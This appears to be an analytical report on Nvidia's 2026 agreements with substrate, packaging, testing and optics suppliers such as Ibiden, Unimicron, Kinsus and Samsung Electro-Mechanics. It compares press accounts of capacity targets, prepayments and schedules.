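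Ibiden's plans have since grown. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Supplier Ibiden Bets $12.5 Billion on AI Chip Substrates*, cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the company will build four more factory buildings in Ono for about 2 trillion yen, three and a half times its annual revenue. The board has so far approved less than a tenth of that amount, 171.5 billion yen, for a first step. Ibiden signed a basic agreement for the land only on 30 November, so most of these buildings will probably be finished too late to help with the ramp in early 2028.

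Unimicron, which has a capacity-reservation agreement with Nvidia, should start ramping up its new lines sooner, in the second quarter of 2027, and reach full output by the middle of 2028. *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) places the expansion at Unimicron's Guangfu plant in Hsinchu, Taiwan. Journalists report that the plant will make more "KF substrate" but do not explain the term. "KF" may just stand for Kuang Fu, an older spelling of Guangfu.

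Unimicron also bought a factory in Hukou from the tyre maker Bridgestone in September for more than 10 billion Taiwan dollars (about 308 million US dollars). Wang reports that Nvidia is also said to be strongly backing this site. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, a new supplier to Nvidia, can deliver from its existing lines in South Korea while it builds more.

Wang writes that all three substrate makers will receive prepayments, whereas DoNews and 张 mention a prepayment only for Ibiden. Both may be right, since a reservation agreement can include a prepayment, but Nvidia's cash commitment to Unimicron remains unclear.

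### What "2.5 times" could mean

Press accounts of the target differ. DoNews and Wang report a rise *to* 2.5 times current capacity. Frontier's *NVIDIA's Capacity Push Changes the CIO AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) describes an increase *by* 2.5 times, which taken literally means 3.5 times current capacity and growth of 52 per cent a year. 张 uses "to" in the headline and "by" in the text.

The target is much more likely to be an increase "to" 2.5 times current capacity than "by" 2.5 times, which would mean 3.5 times current capacity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026) says the target is a total, and many people write "by 2.5 times" when they mean "to". The Ibiden agreement also supports this reading. Suppose the Ono plant makes half of Nvidia's substrates today. Tripling its output would bring the total to twice the present level, and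 the other suppliers would have to double their half to reach 2.5 times. To reach 3.5 times, they would have to quadruple it, which seems a lot to expect from one new supplier and one expansion in Hsinchu.

Nvidia has not published the base for its 2.5 times target, and accounts differ on whose capacity it includes. DoNews describes the target as covering substrates for Nvidia's products, while Wang describes it as covering the total capacity of the three suppliers. Only new output would count under Wang's version. Under DoNews's, a line that Samsung Electro-Mechanics switches from another customer to Nvidia would also count, even though the world's supply of substrates stays the same. DoNews's version makes more sense, since Nvidia has little reason to set a target for substrates that will go to AMD or Intel, but it means Nvidia could meet part of the target by taking capacity from other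 buyers.

Suppliers will go along with Nvidia only up to a point. Wang reports that AMD, Intel and Broadcom are also placing large orders and offering to share the risk of expansion, and that substrate makers want to spread their capacity over several customers in case AI demand falls.

The unit of the target, whether area or pieces, is also unpublished and matters at least as much as the base. Goldman Sachs forecasts that the typical AI substrate will grow to 2.8 times its present area in 2027. If the target refers to area and all Nvidia's products made that change, 2.5 times the capacity would produce about 11 per cent fewer substrates than today, before any loss of yield. If it refers to pieces, the suppliers would need seven times the present area capacity to meet it after the same change. Nvidia's products will not all move to the largest size at once, so both figures should considerably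 overstate the effect of larger substrates.

The growth will also be uneven. Until Unimicron's new lines start in spring 2027, the extra supply has to come mostly from existing lines, and Ibiden's expansion adds nothing before 2028. Unimicron plans to take 12 to 15 months to go from first production to full output. If Ibiden takes as long, its Ono plant will reach full output in the first half of 2029, a few months before October 2029, which is three years after the announcement.

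### Packaging, testing and optics

The other agreements cover the steps before and after the chip is mounted on the substrate. After TSMC has made the dies, a testing company probes them on the wafer to avoid wasting an interposer and expensive memory on a faulty die. A packaging company joins the good dies and the memory on the interposer and mounts the assembly on the substrate. The finished package is tested again before a manufacturer such as Foxconn builds it into a server.

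The chips in network switches go through similar steps, and some also need optical engines, small devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. These engines usually sit in plugs at the edge of the switch. In co-packaged optics, they sit beside the switch chip in the same package, so the electrical signal travels only a very short distance.

| Step | Supplier and place | Target | Timing |
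|---|---|---|---|
| Substrates | Ibiden, Japan | 3 times the plant's present capacity | ramp from first quarter of 2028 |
| Substrates | Unimicron, Taiwan | no multiple published | ramp from second quarter of 2027, full by mid-2028 |
| Substrates | Samsung Electro-Mechanics, South Korea | no multiple published | deliveries from 2026 |
| Interposers | Amkor, South Korea | more than 4 times | end of 2028 |
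| Testing | KYEC in the US; other sites in Taiwan and Singapore | 2 times Nvidia's total | between 2026 and 2027 |
| Optical engines | SPIL, Taiwan | 15 times, then double that | mid-2027, then end of 2028 |

Amkor has the largest commitments with a published value. In July, Amkor (2026) announced a partnership with Nvidia worth 1.5 billion dollars, including a prepayment towards packaging capacity in the United States. Amkor gives this sum as the value of the whole agreement, which also covers development work, although The Next Web's *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* describes all of it as a prepayment. In September, Amkor added a second phase to its Arizona campus that will nearly triple the planned cleanroom space to about 93,000 square metres and bring the cost to about 12 billion dollars, roughly eight times Nvidia's July commitment.

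The October agreement adds 1.3 billion dollars for South Korea. 智通财经's *AI智能体狂潮传导至先进封装! 英伟达加码Amkor(AMKR.US)产能，30亿美元合作打开增长空间* (2026) reports that Amkor puts its agreements with Nvidia in the two countries at about 3 billion dollars in total. The two published sums add up to 2.8 billion, so the total is probably rounded. The Korean target is to increase capacity for interposer wafers, the silicon discs from which interposers are cut, by more than 300 per cent. Much of this depends on a building that Amkor has only just begun. Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026) reported the start of construction in Gwangju on 11 November.

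KYEC will receive a prepayment of 1.1 billion dollars for test facilities and equipment in the United States, with volume production due in April 2027. Expanded testing in Singapore should reach volume production in February 2027. KYEC and SPIL were testing and assembling Nvidia's chips more than two decades ago, according to NVIDIA's *How the World's Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026). The October plan covers only optical engines at SPIL; Nvidia added advanced packaging there in November.

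The multiples in the table are not directly comparable. SPIL's target implies 30 times the present output of optical engines by the end of 2028, with half of that in place within about eight months. This is plausible only if present output is very small. Amkor's multiple covers one company's interposer capacity in one country, while TSMC makes interposers and packages Nvidia's processors in its own factories.

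The new test sites should be running by spring 2027, nearly a year before Ibiden's new lines make their first substrates. Frontier points out that relieving a shortage at one stage can move it to another, and that the announced figures are targets and reservations for capacity that in many cases does not exist yet. If every supplier keeps to its schedule, the substrates from Ono and the interposers from Gwangju will be among the last to arrive.

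### The evidence for a bottleneck

In Berlin, Huang gave the reason for the plan: "Demand is extraordinary. Capacity is the constraint." Nvidia's results are consistent with this but don't prove it. In the quarter that ended on 26 July, its revenue was 96.2 billion dollars, 106 per cent more than a year earlier, and 89 billion of it came from data-centre products.

Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, reports that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors in August that annual revenue could double the following year if supply allowed. Martin puts the shortfall at roughly 100 billion dollars. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%*, reports that Nvidia expects growth of around 70 per cent that year and that its supply covers about 70 per cent of demand.

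These figures don't all fit together. If demand would support a doubling and supply allows growth of 70 per cent, Nvidia can meet 170/200, or 85 per cent, of demand. The estimate of 100 billion dollars also suggests a smaller gap than Chen's. Even at the current quarterly rate, Nvidia sells about 385 billion dollars of products a year, and if that were only 70 per cent of demand, the missing sales would be 165 billion. The "70 per cent" may therefore be the growth that Nvidia can supply, mistaken for the share of demand it can meet. A gap of 15 per cent would be half the one in Chen's headline, though still large for a company of this size.

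Nvidia is also the source of all these numbers, and a company whose growth slows to 70 per cent has reason to blame short supply rather than weak demand. The prepayments are better evidence of a shortage, because Nvidia would be unlikely to pay billions of dollars for capacity it did not expect to need. They are not conclusive, since reserving capacity also keeps it from competitors, which could be worth paying for even if substrates were less scarce.

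Some of the demand depends on Nvidia's own money. Martin writes that Nvidia uses its financial strength to turn demand from AI laboratories and other influential buyers into sales, which adds to the shortages. If Nvidia became less willing to support these customers, the bottleneck would ease even without new factories.

None of this is specific to substrates. In June, Huang said that Nvidia had already doubled its capacity for the second half of 2026 and that "capacity is tight all over the supply chain" (Taipei Times, *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year*, 2026). The case that substrates in particular are limiting output rests on the substrate makers' full order books and rising prices, and on forecasts such as Wang's that the supply gap in high-end substrates will widen in 2027 and 2028.

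Nvidia evidently wanted more than three substrate suppliers. On 27 October, six days after the announcement, Wang reported that the company was discussing investments in plants or equipment with AT&S, Nan Ya PCB, Kinsus and LIST, a subsidiary of the Taiwanese circuit-board maker Zhen Ding. Three weeks later, Nvidia announced its agreement with Kinsus.

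## The announcement of 17 November 2026 and the Kinsus agreement

Nvidia announced the Kinsus agreement on the day it published its third-quarter results. Revenue was 115.8 billion dollars, 103 per cent more than a year earlier, according to a summary published alongside DoNews' *英伟达投资超10亿美元支持景硕扩产ABF基板* (2026). (The summary labels this as nine-month revenue, but Nvidia took in 96.2 billion in the second quarter alone.) Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, was also interim chief executive. Jensen Huang had resigned earlier in the month, and the board said it had no intention of bringing him back, but it brought him back on 23 November.

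### A press release about six suppliers

Kress named the new agreements on the earnings call, and Nvidia gave the details in a press release about six companies: Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, SPIL and TSMC. Part of the release was not new, since the Amkor agreements date from July and October. Nvidia also reported that it had begun volume shipments of its Vera CPU and of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized computer. Both depend on TSMC's chipmaking and CoWoS packaging. Foxconn will work more closely with Nvidia on the next processors and network equipment, using its factories in Asia, North America and Europe. Neither company announced a capacity figure.

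Nvidia made the new commitments with Kinsus, SPIL and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, amending its October agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics. SPIL will expand advanced packaging in Taiwan with what Nvidia calls "multibillion-dollar funding", and will dedicate more capacity to Nvidia by mid-2029. Its new lines will make interposers, add solder bumps, and assemble and test packages. Focus Taiwan's *SPIL breaks ground on advanced IC packaging, testing plant in Yunlin* (2026) reports that SPIL broke ground in August on a CoWoS plant in Yunlin County costing 100 billion Taiwan dollars (3.11 billion US dollars). Nvidia did not say whether its money is for that plant, but the sums are of a similar order of magnitude.

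For SPIL, Nvidia published a rough idea of the money and no capacity figure. For Kinsus it published a capacity figure and no money.

Taiwanese media paid as much attention to the announcement's timing as to its terms. *粉碎危機！輝達首度出面固樁 台積電、鴻海等6台廠齊發力*, an article on the broadcaster Sanlih's news site (三立新聞網), presented the announcement as Nvidia's response to worries about Huang's departure. Nvidia may well have chosen the date or the wording with those worries in mind. But Wang had already reported talks between Nvidia and Kinsus on 27 October, when Huang was still in charge, so Nvidia did not improvise the agreement in response to them.

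### The company

Kinsus is the substrate arm of Pegatron, a Taiwanese contract electronics manufacturer, and is listed separately on the Taiwan stock exchange. It makes ABF substrates as well as the simpler kind used in phones and memory. Pegatron builds Nvidia's servers, so Nvidia deals with the same group near both ends of the supply chain. Scott Chen, Kinsus's chief executive, said the company had worked with Nvidia for more than a decade.

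Kinsus has about half the revenue of Ibiden. Its sales in August 2026 were a record 4.81 billion Taiwan dollars, or about 150 million US dollars, according to 三立新聞網's *Vera Rubin大單在手！「這檔」喊到900元 法人看好明年EPS狂飆30元*. At that rate, its annual sales would be about 1.8 billion US dollars. The same article cites a forecast that Kinsus would use 95 per cent of its capacity by the fourth quarter. Kinsus therefore has almost no spare capacity to offer Nvidia before new lines open, unless it takes some from other customers.

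Kinsus's profits have recovered sharply from the slump. 三立新聞網's *明年EPS上看30元！「這大廠」挾ABF需求大爆發 法人喊目標價900元* reports third-quarter earnings of 4.60 Taiwan dollars a share, up 513 per cent from a year earlier. The increase is so large mostly because Kinsus earned little in the same quarter of 2025, about 0.75 Taiwan dollars a share based on these figures.

Kinsus seems to supply Nvidia mainly with substrates for the CPUs that work alongside its AI processors. 三立新聞網's *通吃輝達Vera CPU大單！「這大廠」Q3獲利年增暴衝603% 目標價喊1000元* reports that Kinsus makes about half the substrates for Grace, Nvidia's first server CPU, and that analysts expect it to make between 80 per cent and all of those for Vera, the successor. Neither Nvidia nor Kinsus has confirmed these brokers' estimates.

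Much of the reporting on the substrate shortage concerns the very large substrates under AI processors such as Rubin. If the estimates are right, the agreement would not directly relieve that shortage, because it would supply more CPU substrates. These would still matter, because Nvidia needs 36 Vera CPUs as well as 72 Rubin processors to ship each Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Nvidia also sells Vera for running AI agents.

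Kinsus's gain in share would also explain part of the expansion. Kinsus would need 1.6 times the capacity to go from supplying half of one CPU's substrates to 80 per cent of the next one's, even if Nvidia sold no more CPUs than before. Supplying all of them would take twice the capacity and would leave Nvidia dependent on a single company for the part while it is otherwise looking for more substrate suppliers.

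Nvidia has not said which products the new lines will serve. It said only that they will make "advanced ABF package substrates" for its computing platforms, so Kinsus may also be preparing to make substrates for the AI processors themselves.

### The terms

Kinsus plans to expand the ABF capacity it dedicates to Nvidia at its Youth campus in Taoyuan, near Taipei. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the target for the added capacity is the third quarter of 2028. The agreement runs for several years, but Nvidia did not publish its exact length, the price, the number of substrates or what happens if either side fails to meet its commitments.

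Nvidia's English and Chinese texts differ on the size of the expansion. The English text says capacity would grow "by more than 3.5x over current levels", which literally means to more than 4.5 times the current level. *黃仁勳不在場、承諾照樣到位！供應鏈背書挺AI 擴產合作曝光* (蘇, 2026) reproduces the Chinese version, in which capacity grows *to* more than 3.5 times the current level. Because the Chinese wording is unambiguous, the intended figure is almost certainly more than 3.5 times current capacity.

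The baseline for the figure is less clear. "Current levels" could refer to everything Kinsus now makes for Nvidia or only to what it makes at the Youth campus. Under the narrower reading, Kinsus's total supply to Nvidia would grow by less if it also supplies Nvidia from other sites. For example, if the Youth campus makes half of Kinsus's Nvidia substrates today, raising its output to 3.5 times the current level would bring the total to 2.25 times, assuming output at the other sites stayed the same.

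Most of the increase is probably new capacity. Nvidia wrote that the agreement would add manufacturing capacity, and the 2027 start date suggests new lines, since Kinsus could reassign existing ones sooner. As with the October target, though, Kinsus could meet part of this target by switching lines from other customers to Nvidia.

The schedule is tight. Unimicron has allowed 12 to 15 months for its own new lines to go from first production to full output. If Kinsus needs as long, it has to start production by about September 2027 to reach full output in the third quarter of 2028. A start in December would delay full output to the end of 2028 or later. However, Nvidia may not have meant full output. In the Chinese text, the added capacity will be "in place" by the third quarter of 2028, which could mean that the machines are installed but not yet running at full output.

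### What 3.5 times amounts to

The middle of the third quarter of 2028 is about 21 months after the announcement. Growing to 3.5 times in that period means slightly more than doubling every year on average. But the new lines produce nothing before the second half of 2027, so nearly all of the growth has to come in little more than a year.

The effect on Nvidia's substrate supply depends on how much of it Kinsus provides today, which neither company has published. For illustration, if Kinsus made a tenth of Nvidia's substrates, its expansion would increase Nvidia's total supply by a quarter, and if it made a twentieth, by an eighth.

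It is also unclear whether this is in addition to Nvidia's October target of 2.5 times its present substrate capacity within three years. EconoTimes links that target to Nvidia's three October substrate agreements, none of which was with Kinsus. Nvidia wrote in November that its new commitments "build on" that plan, which suggests an addition, but Nvidia may have already counted Kinsus in the target.

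The table compares three possibilities. Nvidia may have included Kinsus's growth in the target. The target may apply only to the October suppliers, which in this example make all the substrates that Kinsus does not. Or Nvidia may have set a target for its total supply assuming that Kinsus would not grow, in which case all the new capacity is extra.

| Kinsus's share of Nvidia's substrates today (assumed) | Kinsus included in target | Target covers only October suppliers | Kinsus's growth all extra |
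|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 times | 2.55 times | 2.63 times |
| 10% | 2.5 times | 2.6 times | 2.75 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 2.7 times | 3 times |

Unless Kinsus is already a large supplier, the answer changes Nvidia's total by a tenth at most. There is some reason to expect a smaller change. Nvidia was talking to Kinsus within a week of announcing the target, so its planners probably had some idea of what Kinsus could contribute. Nvidia also repeated the figure of 2.5 times without raising it, even though investors were looking for reassurance that day.

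Kinsus may matter more for the timing of substrate supply than for its volume. Its added capacity is due about a year before the deadline for the October target, and Ibiden's expansion at Ono will only start ramping up in early 2028. Kinsus and Unimicron could therefore account for much of the new supply in the second half of 2028.

### The money

Within a day or two of the announcement, several outlets reported that Nvidia would put more than US$1 billion in cash into the Youth campus. DoNews was among them, but its article is labelled as written by an AI model. 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳去職後時代 輝達投10億仍跌停是它* gives the same figure and attributes it to Nvidia. The press release does not give the sum, so it may come from the earnings call or from Kinsus.

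Better evidence came from Pegatron, Kinsus's parent company. 三立新聞網's *大和碩AI軍團3／景碩股價飆市值甩尾 童子賢揭輝達300億現金贊助內幕*, republished from *Mirror Weekly* on 25 November, puts Nvidia's contribution at 33 billion Taiwan dollars and presents Pegatron's chairman, Tung Tzu-hsien, as the source of the inside account. The sum was slightly over a billion US dollars at the exchange rate of the time, so the reports agree.

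A billion dollars is less than a day's revenue for Nvidia but about seven months' revenue for Kinsus. It is also close to the 171.5 billion yen that Ibiden's board has approved for the first step of its new buildings.

In an interview that Nvidia published the day before the announcement, Debora Shoquist, who runs the company's operations, said a supplier needs the technical skill, the willingness to try something new and the financial strength to invest, and "if you only have two, you have to invest in the company". She was speaking generally and gave makers of optical parts as her example, but Kinsus would fit the description. It has long experience with Nvidia's products, and its balance sheet could not easily carry an expansion of this size.

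Press reports call the money an investment, a capital injection and a sponsorship. Nvidia may be buying shares, which would make it a part-owner of Kinsus, or prepaying for capacity, which would oblige Kinsus to supply it with substrates. A prepayment is more likely, because Nvidia has used prepayments with Ibiden, Amkor and KYEC, and because the reports tie the money to a particular plant and to future supply.

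KYEC, another Nvidia supplier, revealed more about its agreement in October than Kinsus has. *輝達預付資金助美國擴產！京元電簽測試產能合作協議 同步取消3億美元背書保證* (黃, 2026) reports that KYEC described the agreement to the stock exchange as a customer prepayment, which Nvidia would recover through deductions from its testing bills. The agreement ends when the deductions have used up the prepayment. KYEC left out the amount, which became public a week later. The amount of the Kinsus agreement has been widely reported, but there is no comparable account of how Nvidia gets its money back.

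Kinsus had decided to expand well before November. In February its board approved 23.5 billion Taiwan dollars (744 million US dollars) for ABF equipment over three years, according to *Kinsus approves US$744M ABF expansion on clear three-year demand outlook* (Wang and Li). Kinsus committed more in August, when *Kinsus boosts spending as global IC substrate supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026) reported strong demand for substrates for CPUs, AI processors and custom chips.

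Nvidia may therefore be paying partly for machines that Kinsus would have bought anyway. If so, its money buys priority over other customers more than additional substrates. But Nvidia's reported contribution is 40 per cent larger than the whole February equipment budget, which suggests a considerably bigger project than Kinsus had planned at the start of the year, unless equipment prices have risen enormously.

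The size of the contribution also suggests that Nvidia already uses more than a tiny share of Kinsus's ABF capacity. If Nvidia used 5 per cent today, increasing that to 3.5 times as much would expand Kinsus's total ABF capacity by only an eighth, and a billion dollars would be a very high price for that. If Nvidia used 40 per cent, the same increase would double Kinsus's ABF capacity, which is more consistent with a contribution of that size.

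三立新聞網's *訂單一路看到2030年！「這大廠」獨吞Vera CPU載板大單 目標價曝光* reports that the agreement secures Nvidia's supply for five years, until 2030. If it runs to the end of that year, Nvidia will have the full new capacity for little more than two of the five years, from the third quarter of 2028. DoNews reports that Nvidia also intends to join further expansions at Kinsus if the Youth campus proves too small. This would make sense for both companies, but DoNews's article is machine-written, so it is weak evidence.

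The price Nvidia will pay for the substrates is unknown but matters to Kinsus at least as much as the billion dollars. 三立新聞網's *供需吃緊加持！「ABF大廠」 Q4毛利率有望衝上33% 目標價上看1280元* reports price increases of up to 20 per cent in the fourth quarter of 2026, partly because low-expansion glass cloth is scarce. If the agreement fixes prices at today's level, Kinsus gives up any later increases but is protected against a slump like the one in 2023. If prices follow the market, Nvidia has secured capacity but may still have to pay more for it.

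### How investors and analysts reacted

On the morning of 19 November, the second trading day in Taiwan after the announcement, Kinsus's shares fell by the daily limit of 10 per cent. Shares in Unimicron and Nan Ya PCB also fell sharply. 三立新聞網 blamed the falls on market-wide swings, high valuations and uncertainty about how fast Nvidia's new products were shipping.

The fall is poor evidence that investors disliked the agreement. Kinsus's competitors fell with it, though a bad deal for Kinsus would have given them no obvious reason to, and Taiwan's memory makers were down the same morning. Investors had also known about the talks for three weeks, so the share price may already have reflected some of the good news. In October, KYEC's shares also slipped, by 1.6 per cent, on the morning after it announced its own prepayment from Nvidia, 黃 reported.

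Analysts remained positive about Kinsus. On 16 November, the day before the announcement, 三立新聞網 cited an unnamed Taiwanese broker that expected the company to earn 29.66 Taiwan dollars a share in 2027 and set a price target of 900. A week later, the same outlet cited an unnamed broker that expected 40.7 Taiwan dollars a share and set a target of 1,000.

The broker's higher forecast for 2027 is based mainly on Kinsus's larger share of Vera substrates and a gross margin of up to 35 per cent. The new lines add little to it because they will open in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and low early yields could reduce profit that year.

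Analysts were also more cautious in their price targets than in their profit forecasts. A target of 900 was 30 times the earnings expected for 2027, while the target of 1,000 was 25 times. All the targets reported after the agreement were below the 1,280 that 三立新聞網 had reported in October, even though the profit forecast had risen by more than a third. The targets may come from different brokers, so the drop may not mean that any one firm lowered its target.

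## Samsung Electro-Mechanics, from new supplier in October to amended agreement in November

Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes electronic components and is based in Suwon, south of Seoul. Its largest shareholder is Samsung Electronics, the maker of phones and memory chips, but the two companies have separate stock-market listings, factories and customers. News reports sometimes call either company "Samsung", as in EconoTimes' *Samsung and NVIDIA Expand South Korean Substrate Output for AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's substrate agreement is with Samsung Electro-Mechanics, not Samsung Electronics.

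The company mainly makes MLCCs, camera modules and package substrates. *엔비디아, 삼성전기 기판에 공동투자…LG이노텍과 '로봇 눈' 개발* (권, 2026) reports that it could make 366,000 square metres of substrates in the first half of 2026 and used 89 per cent of that capacity, up from 70 per cent in 2025. That half-year capacity exceeds the 213,600 square metres of high-end ABF substrates that DIGITIMES expects the whole world to need in 2027. Unless the two figures measure area differently, much of the company's capacity must be for simpler substrates, such as those in phones and memory.

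The company's FC-BGA lines, which make substrates for large processors, are fuller. Securities firms estimated that they ran at a little over 90 per cent of capacity in the second quarter, close to the practical limit for a factory that has to stop for maintenance and product changes. *Samsung Electro-Mechanics W6.78tr buildout gets customer backing* (Moon, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Chang Duck-hyun, said in March that demand for server and data-centre FC-BGA substrates was more than 50 per cent above capacity. The company could therefore meet at most two-thirds of that demand.

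Samsung Electro-Mechanics had a large customer for data-centre substrates before Nvidia. Silicon Semiconductor's *Samsung Electro Mechanics collaborates with AMD* describes its partnership with AMD, Nvidia's rival, and a factory that can build capacitors and even chips into the substrate. Samsung Electro-Mechanics (2025) also announced a preliminary agreement with Sumitomo Chemical of Japan to set up a joint venture for glass cores, which would replace today's resin ones.

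### The Sejong plan of September 2026

On 28 September, three weeks before the agreement with Nvidia, Samsung Electro-Mechanics announced that it would spend 4.27 trillion won (about $3.14 billion) on new FC-BGA lines at its plant in Sejong, a city in central South Korea. This is the most the company has ever spent on a single product, according to *Samsung Electro-Mechanics to invest $3.14 bil. for substrate plant in Sejong* (Nam, 2026). The spending runs until May 2028, and mass production should begin in September 2028.

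Moon reports that the planned investment equals 43.6 per cent of the company's equity at the end of 2025, which implies equity of about 9.8 trillion won. 东方财富网's *三星电机投资4.27万亿韩元扩建封装基板生产设施* (2026) reports that both the amount and the period may change as the project proceeds.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics said that global technology companies would pay part of the capital expenditure and guarantee the volumes they buy over the medium to long term, but it did not name them or say how much they would contribute. Korean media reported at the time that the customers had paid trillions of won in advance and that Nvidia had paid the most. Samsung Electro-Mechanics has not confirmed this.

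Samsung Electro-Mechanics also announced that its Vietnamese subsidiary would spend 2.51 trillion won on a substrate plant by April 2028. 권 counts this as FC-BGA expansion, bringing the total to 6.78 trillion won, but Moon notes that the filing did not specify the plant's products or customers. Only the Sejong investment can safely be counted towards substrates for AI servers.

Both projects are small compared with the company's long-term pledges. In July it pledged that by 2040 it would invest 8 trillion won in the central region that includes Sejong and 15 trillion won in and around the southern port of Busan. The Busan figure covers 14 years, so it is of little use for estimating how much substrate capacity the company will add there before 2029.

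### The October agreement

On 21 October, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Nvidia announced a multiyear agreement under which they will jointly pay for dedicated lines in Sejong and Busan. The lines will make ABF substrates for Nvidia's processors and the chips in its high-speed network switches. Deliveries were due to start in 2026. Evertiq reports that neither company disclosed the size of the investment or how they will divide it.

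*Nvidia broadens ties with Korean component makers* (Lee, 2026) quotes Nvidia's Debora Shoquist as saying the agreement "broadens our network of substrate partners". According to 권, it was the first time Nvidia had officially named Samsung Electro-Mechanics as a substrate supplier. However, the company was already thought to be supplying substrates for Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, a processor specialized in running language models. The "new supplier" may therefore have been supplying Nvidia before the announcement, which would help explain how deliveries could start so quickly.

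The October agreement probably identified one of the customers behind the September plan, since both announcements involve the same site, the same product and customers' money. If so, the Sejong lines in the two announcements are largely the same lines, and adding them together would double-count them. The Busan lines are separate, because the September plan covered only Sejong and Vietnam.

Samsung Electro-Mechanics expects its sales volume to Nvidia to grow at a double-digit rate each year from 2026, and expects Nvidia to take "a significant portion" of its annual substrate capacity by 2028. In Korean coverage, 권 gives the average growth rate as double digits *or more*, meaning at least 10 per cent.

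The growth forecast means little without a starting volume. If Nvidia took 5 per cent of the company's substrate capacity in 2026 and total capacity did not change, growth of 10 per cent a year would bring Nvidia's share to 6 per cent in 2028, growth of 50 per cent would bring it to 11 per cent, and doubling each year would bring it to 20 per cent. Few people would call 6 per cent a significant portion, so either sales to Nvidia are already substantial or the company expects them to grow much faster than 10 per cent a year.

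It is also unclear where the substrates for 2028 will come from. The new Sejong lines start mass production in September of that year, so they will run for only four months, at low initial output. Nvidia's share in 2028 will therefore come mostly from existing lines, or from new ones in Busan, for which the companies have published no schedule. The existing FC-BGA lines are nearly full, so Samsung Electro-Mechanics would have to make less for other customers to give Nvidia a significant portion of them, unless the Vietnamese plant takes over some of that work.

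### The reported 3.7 trillion won

The day after the October announcement, the Maeil Business Newspaper, a Korean daily, reported that Nvidia would invest 2.6 trillion won and Tesla 1.1 trillion won in the Sejong lines. Reuters' *Samsung Electro-Mechanics gets $2.8 billion chip investment from Tesla, Nvidia, report says* (2026) attributes the figures to the newspaper's unnamed industry sources. EconoTimes notes that the companies have confirmed neither the sum nor Tesla's role.

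The figures are plausible and fit earlier Korean reports that customers had paid trillions of won and that Nvidia had paid the most, although the figures and those reports may come from the same sources. Nvidia's reported share, about $2 billion, would be roughly twice its reported contribution at Kinsus.

But the two customers would then be paying for 87 per cent of the Sejong plan, and Nvidia alone for 61 per cent, which seems too much to call "part" of the capital expenditure. The newspaper mentioned only Sejong, but one possible explanation is that the 3.7 trillion won also covers Busan, where Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Nvidia said some of the dedicated lines would be.

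Even if the total is wrong, Tesla's involvement would mean that Nvidia could not count on getting everything the new Sejong lines make. A customer that provides nearly a third of the outside funding will want its own share of the output.

### Two accounts of the November amendment

Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics each described the November agreement in their own press release, and the Korean company's account goes much further.

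Nvidia wrote that it and Samsung Electro-Mechanics had amended their existing substrate agreement "to improve operational capabilities at existing factories" and so support higher production of Nvidia's computing platforms. It said the amendment builds on the collaboration in Sejong and Busan announced in October. Nvidia gave no capacity figure, date or sum of money for the amendment, though in the same release it gave a capacity multiple and a schedule for Kinsus.

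Samsung Electro-Mechanics published its account on 18 November, Korean time. Evertiq's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Nvidia strengthen collaboration on AI infrastructure* (2026) follows it closely. Like Nvidia, the company says it will improve operations at its existing plants in Sejong and Busan. It adds that it will supply more substrates for Nvidia's next-generation graphics processors and that the collaboration will now include MLCCs. It also says Nvidia is reviewing further funding for both sites.

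The extra money would pay for more production facilities and advanced manufacturing equipment, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전기·엔비디아, GPU용 기판 협력 확대…추가 자금 지원 검토*. With these, the company plans full-scale mass production from 2029.

| Point | Nvidia's account | Samsung Electro-Mechanics' account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better operations at existing factories | stated | stated | agreed |
| Substrates for processors and network switches from Sejong and Busan | stated | stated | agreed in October |
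| More substrates for next-generation graphics processors | only higher production of its platforms in general | stated, without a quantity | direction shared, amount unpublished |
| MLCCs | only in a quotation from Chang | stated, without volumes, prices or dates | stated by the supplier |
| Further funding from Nvidia | absent | Nvidia is "reviewing" it | under consideration |
| Full-scale mass production from 2029 | absent | planned | supplier's plan |

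Press coverage is unclear about whether Nvidia has agreed to additional funding. Nam lists additional financial support as something the expanded partnership "includes", but later writes that Nvidia is only considering it, which matches the company's own wording. According to Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Nvidia agreed in October to large-scale funding for the dedicated lines. The November review concerns money beyond that, and neither company has published an amount.

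It is also unclear whether the supply agreement covers MLCCs. Nam's article includes them, but the company's release describes only a wider "scope of their collaboration", which could mean a binding order or just joint engineering work. EconoTimes' *Samsung Electro-Mechanics Adds MLCCs to Nvidia's AI Partnership* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not mention MLCCs at all, which is slightly too strong. Nvidia's release does mention them, but only where Chang describes his company as a "total solution provider" that combines MLCCs with substrates.

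The two companies' accounts differ but do not contradict each other. Nvidia was summarizing agreements with six suppliers and devoted two sentences and Chang's quotation to this one. Samsung Electro-Mechanics was writing for its own investors and had good reason to mention anything that might lead to more business. Still, Nvidia has publicly committed itself only to what is in its own account, which omits the more valuable items, the MLCCs and the further funding.

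EconoTimes also points out that the company did not explain how its 2029 goal fits with deliveries in 2026 and a large share for Nvidia by 2028. The dates are compatible if they describe different lines, with existing lines supplying Nvidia from 2026 and the new Sejong lines starting in September 2028 and reaching full output during 2029. If Samsung Electro-Mechanics needs 12 to 15 months to reach full output, like Unimicron, it would do so between September and December 2029. But the 2029 plan, as the company presents it, also relies partly on funding that Nvidia has not yet agreed to provide.

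### Why both "new agreement" and "amendment" appear

The summary at the top of Nvidia's release announces "new agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics", but the text below describes a new agreement with Kinsus and an amended one with Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Nam reports that Kress also spoke of "new agreements" with both companies on the earnings call.

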